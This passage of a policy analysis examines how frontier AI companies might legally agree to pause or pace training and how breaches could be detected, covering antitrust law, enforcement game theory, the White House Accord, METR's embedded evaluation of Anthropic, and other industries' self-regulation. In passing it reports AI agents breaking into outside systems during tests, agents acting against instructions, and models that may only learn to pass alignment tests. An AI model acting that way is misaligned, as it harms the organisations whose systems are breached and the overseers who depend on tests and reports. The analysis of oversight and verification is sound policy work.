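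Congress could also write a new exemption. In 2015 it exempted companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, which Felstead supports. The draft covers exchanging information and assistance but doesn't clearly cover a promise to stop training. It would still let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed any exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* also reported resistance in Congress.

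The safest way to pause is to have the government require it. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, even if they all stop on the same day. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way, although each would apply to one model, not the whole industry. A court could also order a pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI. If the court ordered a freeze, the companies could comply without fear of antitrust law, but a settlement in which they promised one another to stop would be riskier.

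Informal encouragement from the government does not make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known of and approved their programme. The Supreme Court said officials could not grant immunity this way. So the White House's request that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on standards among themselves would give them little protection if those standards limited how fast they could train models.

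### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield think that some useful kinds of cooperation between AI companies could conflict with EU competition law, but that companies can often reduce the conflict through careful design. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on production, technical development and investment, all of which a pacing agreement could involve.

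However, Article 101 has a written exception that the Sherman Act lacks. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market. They have to prove all four. Developers might argue that safer models are progress and benefit consumers, but if every leading developer stopped at once, they would have trouble showing that enough competition remained.

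The European Commission has sometimes accepted agreements to withdraw products. In 1999 it allowed manufacturers with more than 95% of European washing machine sales to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. It found that buyers would save on electricity and that everyone would benefit from less pollution, while the manufacturers could still compete on price and on better machines. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement not to release models that fail a basic safety test, with each company free to develop models that pass.

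In 2021, by contrast, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They had agreed with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though they had the technology to do better. AI developers say they would be holding back something dangerous, rather than a safeguard as the carmakers did. The Commission would still want evidence of the danger, and its antitrust chief seems unlikely to accept the developers' claim without it. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that the chief regards competition between AI companies as a way to reduce risk.

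## Whether breaches can be detected and punished

A pacing agreement that survived every legal challenge would still fail if members could break it with little consequence. The simplest penalty is for the other companies to go back to racing when one breaks the agreement, which requires no fines or hearings.

### When the threat of racing is enough

In the earlier two-company example, each company chose only once, but companies that compete for years can respond to each other's choices. Suppose each company gets 3 in each period when both hold back and 1 when both race, while a company that races alone gets 5. Each plans to hold back until the other races, and then to race permanently.

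Let *d* be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. An impatient company has a low *d*, and so does one that thinks the contest may soon be over. If both hold back for good, each gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A company that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

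3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A company that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one will keep the agreement.

That assumes the other company notices at once. If a breach stays hidden for two periods, the cheating company collects 5 twice before the racing starts, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*². The weight must then be at least the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. If the breach stays hidden for six periods, the weight must be at least about 0.89.

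Permanent racing is a clumsy penalty, because more racing is what the members wanted to avoid. It also leaves no room for mistakes. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach in 5% of periods, an agreement that everyone kept would probably collapse within 14 periods. A shorter penalty is enough when companies are patient. If they give the next period 0.8 times the weight of the current one, a company that cheats loses more from two periods of racing than it gained, and both sides can then return to restraint.

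None of this works if a company expects cheating to give it a lead its rivals can't close, because they could then no longer retaliate effectively. At a weight of 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9, including 4 from the later periods of racing. Suppose cheating might also produce a permanent lead, worth 40 instead of that 4. A one-in-six chance of that lead would make cheating as attractive as restraint. A company that believes recursive self-improvement is close could easily think its chances are higher.

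### Why a heavier fine can drive members away

A developers' body could fine members that cheat, but very large fines could keep honest companies from joining, because inspectors sometimes fine them by mistake. Suppose membership is worth 6 to a company, following the rules costs it 2, and secretly breaking them is worth 5 more than following them. If inspectors fine half of all cheats and, by mistake, one honest member in ten, the fine must be above 12.5 to deter cheating and below 40 for honest companies to gain, on average, from joining.

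Cheating raises the chance of a fine by 40 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 5/0.4, or 12.5, to deter it. An honest member gets 6 − 2 minus a tenth of the fine, so it would rather stay out if the fine is above 40. The table shows how changing one number affects these limits.

| | Fine that deters cheating | Fine that honest companies will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Above 12.5 | Below 40 |
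| Inspectors catch 80% of cheats | Above 7.1 | Below 40 |
| Inspectors catch only 20% of cheats | Above 50 | Below 40, so no fine works |
| Inspectors wrongly fine only 2% of honest members | Above 10.4 | Below 200 |
| Membership is worth only 3, because few rivals have joined | Above 12.5 | Below 10, so no fine works |

A heavier fine deters cheating but also discourages companies from joining, which limits how large fines can be. Better detection deters cheating without putting off honest companies, and fewer mistakes in identifying breaches would both deter cheating and encourage joining. A legislature can mostly ignore the limit on fines because its rules don't depend on companies choosing to join.

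Mistaken fines are a worry in AI because a company may not know what its own models have done. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. If a rule forbids AI agents from running experiments on their successors, and some agents do so against instructions, inspectors will have to decide whether the company cheated or lost control of them. A careful company might hesitate to join a body that fined both equally.

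### The White House Accord

The White House Accord includes no fines. On 29 September the six companies signed a one-page text under which every company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, Reuters reported.

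| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
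| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

A company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 30 December. The dates do not determine what the auditor may see or when it must finish the audit.

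The Accord does better than SAFA's plans on membership because Meta and SpaceX signed it. It has no Chinese members, so it could support a short American pause but probably not a long one. Its mandate also seems fairly good. According to Infosecurity Magazine, five of the companies sent their chief executives and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. But these executives committed each company only to supervising itself. The text is based on the belief that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to Zuckerberg's position and gives nobody authority to set a common limit.

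The Accord has no way to settle disagreements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but they did not agree on a voting rule or an arbiter. Two companies could interpret "robust internal controls" very differently and both comply.

The Accord is weakest on detecting and punishing breaches. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, and PYMNTS notes that companies don't have to publish their audit results. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That would be hard to do without seeing each other's audits. Even a company that learned of a rival's breach could only complain.

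The Accord may still make each company safer, since an internal team backed by the board could catch problems that nobody was looking for before. That would help a company that wants to keep its promises, but it gives rivals no reason to believe those promises.

### What embedded evaluators can see

In September, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any pacing commitment. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

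Anthropic started giving a team from METR employee-like access on 15 October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could matter, because a company might speed up its progress by changing it.

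Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to them in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier would see more and could publish without permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face.

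These terms were the result of bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would take embedded evaluators too. Google and Meta have so far accepted something smaller, a one-month pilot that METR ran in February and March with all four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally.

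The pilot is a useful precedent because a pacing agreement would work better with the same evaluator inside every company. METR could then tell Google that OpenAI was keeping to a limit without revealing how OpenAI trains its models. If each company hired its own evaluator, Google would have to trust an evaluator that OpenAI had chosen and Google had never worked with.

How far a rival can trust evaluators also depends on where their income comes from. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR relies on donations, though AI companies let it use their models for free in its research, according to Scripps News. Accenture, by contrast, is a paid contractor.

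Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. The last objection seems the most serious, because friendships might soften a report, but a company about to break an agreement could dismiss the evaluators altogether. The other members would have to treat that dismissal as a breach in itself, and the agreement should state this.

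Evaluators can be useful before they find anything themselves. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, for cases where Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It found three break-ins into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

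So a company that was looking for such incidents took seven months to find one of its own. PYMNTS notes that some of the organisations AI models broke into over the summer never noticed. If a breach of a pacing agreement went unnoticed for seven months, and the companies reconsidered their positions monthly, they would have to value each month at least 0.91 times as much as the one before for the threat of racing to deter them.

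### What METR could and could not establish

Anthropic's August risk report argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR in October. They had arranged the review before Anthropic announced the new terms, so they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

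Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The report's internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

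The reviewers could therefore find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, and they learned something that outsiders could not have learned from the published report. But they could not establish that the models were safe or check whether the internal report left anything out. A review like this could not show whether to end a pause that was supposed to last until misalignment was under control.

METR had much better access for a second assessment, which it published on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that the pace was about twice as fast as before, and thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the assessment, agreed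 that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, and judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A pacing agreement would depend on findings like that, and METR could not make this one precise. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the companies had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times that rate, Anthropic would have been within the limit at the bottom of METR's range and going twice as fast as allowed at the top, so no referee could fairly impose a large fine on that evidence.

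Other companies could not have checked the estimate, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote, "We redacted a lot", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it means Anthropic most wants to hide the details from the rivals who would most want to check a report.

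Ajeya Cotra of METR argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them.

Her doubt applies much less to some rules than to others. An evaluator with access to a company's computers can find out whether a training run has stopped, how much computing power it used, and when it started again. She can't yet find out whether a model is safe, or measure a company's rate of progress to within a factor of two. An agreement that limited training runs would therefore be easier to enforce than one that limited progress or risk, although a company could stay within the limit and still find ways to train more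 efficiently.

An evaluator can inspect only the computers she knows about, but cloud providers and employees might notice a secret project elsewhere. If, for example, an evaluator had a 50% chance of discovering the project, an employee a 30% chance of reporting it and a cloud provider a 20% chance, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of them would do so if these chances were independent. They might not be, because a company that hid a project from its evaluators would probably also hide it from most of its staff.

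### How well companies kept earlier pledges

The most thorough count of compliance covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find flaws. It scores the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed a year later. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

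The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft. Eleven scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the average of those scores could not exceed 21%, so 17% is probably correct. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, is misleading because companies without models that make images or sound got full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

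A company can score low without having broken its word, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail can help a thief. Scores can also be too generous. The pledge to protect children was so vague that almost any helpful step satisfied it, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with two child protection organisations even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

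The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership in a developers' body may not be why they kept more of their promises. Forum members also build the most advanced models and have large safety teams, so they may well have taken the same steps without the Forum or the pledge. The Accord does not specify what evidence would show that a company has met its commitments, and it does not call for progress reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include both, with companies reporting after six months, for example.

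Later evidence is more mixed. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The commitments eventually had 20 signatories, and METR counted 12 companies with a published framework by the end of 2025. Many companies had therefore not kept the pledge, even though it was easy to check whether they had published a framework.

Compliance with a framework's requirements is harder to count, because a company can rewrite them. thezvi called the third version of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A company can change such a plan instead of breaching it, so a count of breaches might show perfect compliance with a policy that had steadily weakened.

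*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Amodei defends Anthropic's record to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He accepts that the company has made some mistakes and says it needed the flexibility its new policy gives. He also lists decisions that cost it money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. If so, a leading company will sometimes accept a large loss for safety, but this doesn't show that it would do so because an outside body told it to.

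### The penalties available

A body with good evidence of a breach would still need something to do about it. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Penalty | Who would impose it | Why a company might fear it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Evaluators, employees or the press | Customers and staff may leave | Some people will admire the breach |
| Expulsion | The other members | It loses its vote and its certificate | The others can no longer inspect it |
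| Loss of chips or cloud computing | Suppliers, or a government | It can't train larger models | Chips it already owns keep working |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers | It must cover its own losses | Rich companies can do without |
| Contract damages | A court or an arbitrator | It owes its rivals money | The contract must itself be lawful |
| Fines and orders | A government | It can't escape by resigning | The government must have a suitable law and want to use it |

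Publicity is the only one of these that already works without new contracts or laws, provided that evaluators can publish. But its effect depends on who is reading. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace came out while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding would alarm somebody worried about recursive self-improvement, but it might encourage an investor to buy.

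If the body expels a company that breaks an agreement, its inspectors will probably have to leave the company too, and rivals will know less about what the company is doing just when they have most reason to worry. The body would do better to suspend the company's voting rights and keep inspectors there for as long as the company allows it.

Losing access to chips would hurt a company more each month. If the computing power behind frontier models keeps doubling every six months, then after a year a company that could buy no more chips would have only a quarter of what it needed to keep up. Cloud providers could act faster by cutting off service, but this would hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google and Amazon, so Google could badly damage Anthropic, which has no similar power over Google. Anthropic would be wise to insist that someone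 other than Google decide when to cut off a member.

Insurers could help enforce an agreement by charging less to developers with good reports from their evaluators and cancelling the cover of those that broke the rules. This would matter mainly if a law or large customers required developers to be insured, and if insurers were willing to cover catastrophes.

Members could sign a contract that sets in advance how much a member owes for a breach. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if its purpose is to punish. The harm from a rival's secret six-month lead is hard to measure, so developers would have some room to choose a large figure. They could also deposit the money with a trustee beforehand, so that nobody would have to collect it from a company that refused to pay. But courts generally won't enforce an agreement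 that antitrust law forbids, so a contract to limit training may be of little use without an exemption.

The law already punishes some broken promises, since the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. Facebook settled a case in 2011 over privacy promises that the commission said it had broken, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. If an AI company falsely advertised that an outside auditor had checked its controls, the commission could bring a similar case. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the commission is already investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days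 from early October to produce its report, which should therefore appear around the start of February 2027.

In the Facebook case, eight years passed between the first settlement and the fine. A penalty that slow would do little to deter a company that hoped to build a decisive lead in one year. Cutting off the company's access to computers, or ordering it to stop using the model it built in breach of the agreement, would be more effective, because either would take away the lead, which a fine would leave in place. A private body would need suppliers' help to cut off the computers, and an order to stop using the model would work only if the company obeyed.

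## What self-regulation in other industries shows

Companies in several other industries have agreed on common safety rules even though they had no power to fine one another. Some of these arrangements changed how members behaved, while others had little effect. The difference seems to depend largely on what an outsider could do to a member that ignored the rules.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It also damaged the reputation of other chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People hardly distinguished one company from another unless they lived near a plant.

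The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices. A code might tell a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

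King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

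The firms that belonged at the start were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than similar firms. Afterwards they cut their pollution no faster than non-members did. In some tests, members appeared to improve more slowly, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so the programme may have had no effect. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to them.

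King and Lenox think some companies joined for the reputation and did little of the work, since outsiders couldn't easily tell which companies were doing it. The dirtiest companies had the most to gain from this. If SAFA's certificate were easy to get, it might attract careless AI developers for the same reason.

The programme's record on accidents looks better. Membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants from 1988 to 2001, depending on the statistical method. Members may have needed less persuading to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because an explosion can destroy their own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

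Quality Digest reported that by 2002 only 25% of Responsible Care still went beyond what regulations required, compared with 87% in 1988. After a heated debate, the association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants and other plants, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

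Certification may have achieved so little because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not how much it polluted. The White House Accord could have the same weakness, because each AI company decides what its controls should achieve before an auditor assesses them.

The association still considers the programme a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process accidents. These figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the programme caused the improvement.

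### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American utilities that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and all 26 belonged to INPO.

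INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site, where they also watch operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

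Once a year, INPO's president privately tells the 26 chief executives every site's grade, which the public never learns. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 means the plant must shut down, but INPO has not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates the plants that got a 1.

The industry's own insurance company may look at the grades, and it charges well-run plants less. No utility had resigned from INPO, but if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure their plants, so the utility might eventually lose its licence too.

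INPO also has the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox count only two cases by 2000 in which INPO shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, one of which ended in a shutdown.

The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to close. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

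INPO has also persuaded companies to accept costly delays that the government had not ordered. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, in its first 15 years it got some of them to shut down plants or postpone opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. There is no such evidence for SAFA or the Frontier Model Forum. INPO took time to gain this influence, however. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority.

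INPO has avoided some of the problems that Karpf expects with embedded evaluators. It matches the industry's salaries, so its inspectors have less reason to seek jobs at the plants they inspect. Each utility's share of the budget, which was $99 million in 2010, depends on how many reactors it owns. In his slides, Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its effectiveness partly to its exclusive focus on nuclear safety. The oil spill commission agreed that a safety body shouldn't lobby. It warned the oil industry not to put one inside its lobbying association, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety there anyway.

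American reactors became safer. The commission reports that they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. It is harder to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every American reactor belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of each other*, the main study of INPO, draws on more than a hundred interviews, which can show how executives put pressure on one another but can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

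The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting plants too laxly, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years while both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

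### The gene synthesis consortium

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them, and deliver it by post. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

Three years later, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Together they had about 80% of the world's capacity, according to their announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (ATUM). Members agreed to compare every order with a database of dangerous pathogens and to check who the customer is. They also keep records, refuse suspicious orders and report them to the authorities. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium requires no further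 test after that.

By 2022 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium had 23 members, but IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* put its coverage at only roughly 80% of the industry. That leaves a serious gap, because someone who wants to build a virus needs only one supplier outside the consortium. The same coverage would be an excellent result for a programme to reduce pollution, where cutting most of the pollution does most of the good.

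Suppose every member catches 95% of dangerous orders and an attacker tries ten members. If they don't warn one another, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fill the order. If the attacker can find a company that doesn't screen at all, the members' screening makes no difference. A pause in AI development has the same weakness if one capable developer doesn't join.

Outsiders can at least test the companies by placing orders. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with the FBI's approval, disguising requests for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them DNA.

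In the United States, screening was still voluntary in early 2026 (AEI, *Competitive Compliance*, 2026). *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that on 29 January Senator Tom Cotton, joined by Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would close a gap in the government's existing screening framework, which doesn't cover research without federal funding. The consortium got most of the market to screen without a law, but after 17 years it still needed one to reach the rest.

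### The producers of ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. Five companies made CFCs in the United States. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

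For the next decade the producers mostly fought regulation. In 1980 they and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further limits. DuPont also cut back its research on substitutes. These would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless a law restricted CFCs.

In September 1986 the association changed its position and supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production. By then, scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the US government towards new rules. The producers feared that the United States would regulate alone, leaving their European and Japanese rivals free to sell CFCs. A treaty would bind those rivals too and create a market for substitutes. People still disagree about whether the evidence or the prospect of profit mattered more to DuPont.

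Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by about half by the end of the century. Members had to ban imports of CFCs, and later of products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. Barrett credits these trade sanctions with deterring free riders. A producer that moved to a non-member country to escape the limits would have lost most of its export market.

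In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise. Its chairman refused in early March, saying that the evidence did not yet justify large cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Like Anthropic's offer to slow down, DuPont's promise was conditional, and for 13 years DuPont itself decided whether the condition had been met.

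Governments later strengthened the treaty, and wealthy countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. World production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Compliance isn't perfect, but scientists can check it by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that one CFC was declining too slowly, and they traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

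Governments, not the companies, set the limits and punished those who broke them. The companies gave up their opposition and developed the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, which also helped.

### A review of 161 voluntary schemes

People study these four cases partly because they are unusual. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015) scored 161 voluntary schemes from many industries and countries on whether they met their targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how many companies took part.

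82% of the schemes did poorly on at least one of these measures. Among those with enough information to judge, 64% missed most of their targets, 78% had set weak targets and 57% attracted few companies. The true record may be worse, because the researchers could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures.

Schemes did better when a government threatened to regulate or combined them with laws or taxes. Of these schemes, 34% did at least moderately well on every measure the researchers could score, compared with 8% of the others. The comparison is rough because the others included schemes for which the researchers had no information about government pressure.

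The RSPB is a conservation charity that campaigns for environmental laws, so it had a reason to welcome this result, but King's own research led him to a similar view. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. The later results on Responsible Care suggest such checks achieve little unless the auditors measure the right thing.

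### How frontier AI compares

| | Number of firms | Shared reputation | Could others detect a breach? | Outside threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 160 members by 1996, out of some 1,500 firms | Strong after Bhopal | Rarely, since members graded themselves | New laws for the whole industry, but little danger to a member that ignored the codes | No faster cuts in pollution than among non-members; probably fewer accidents |
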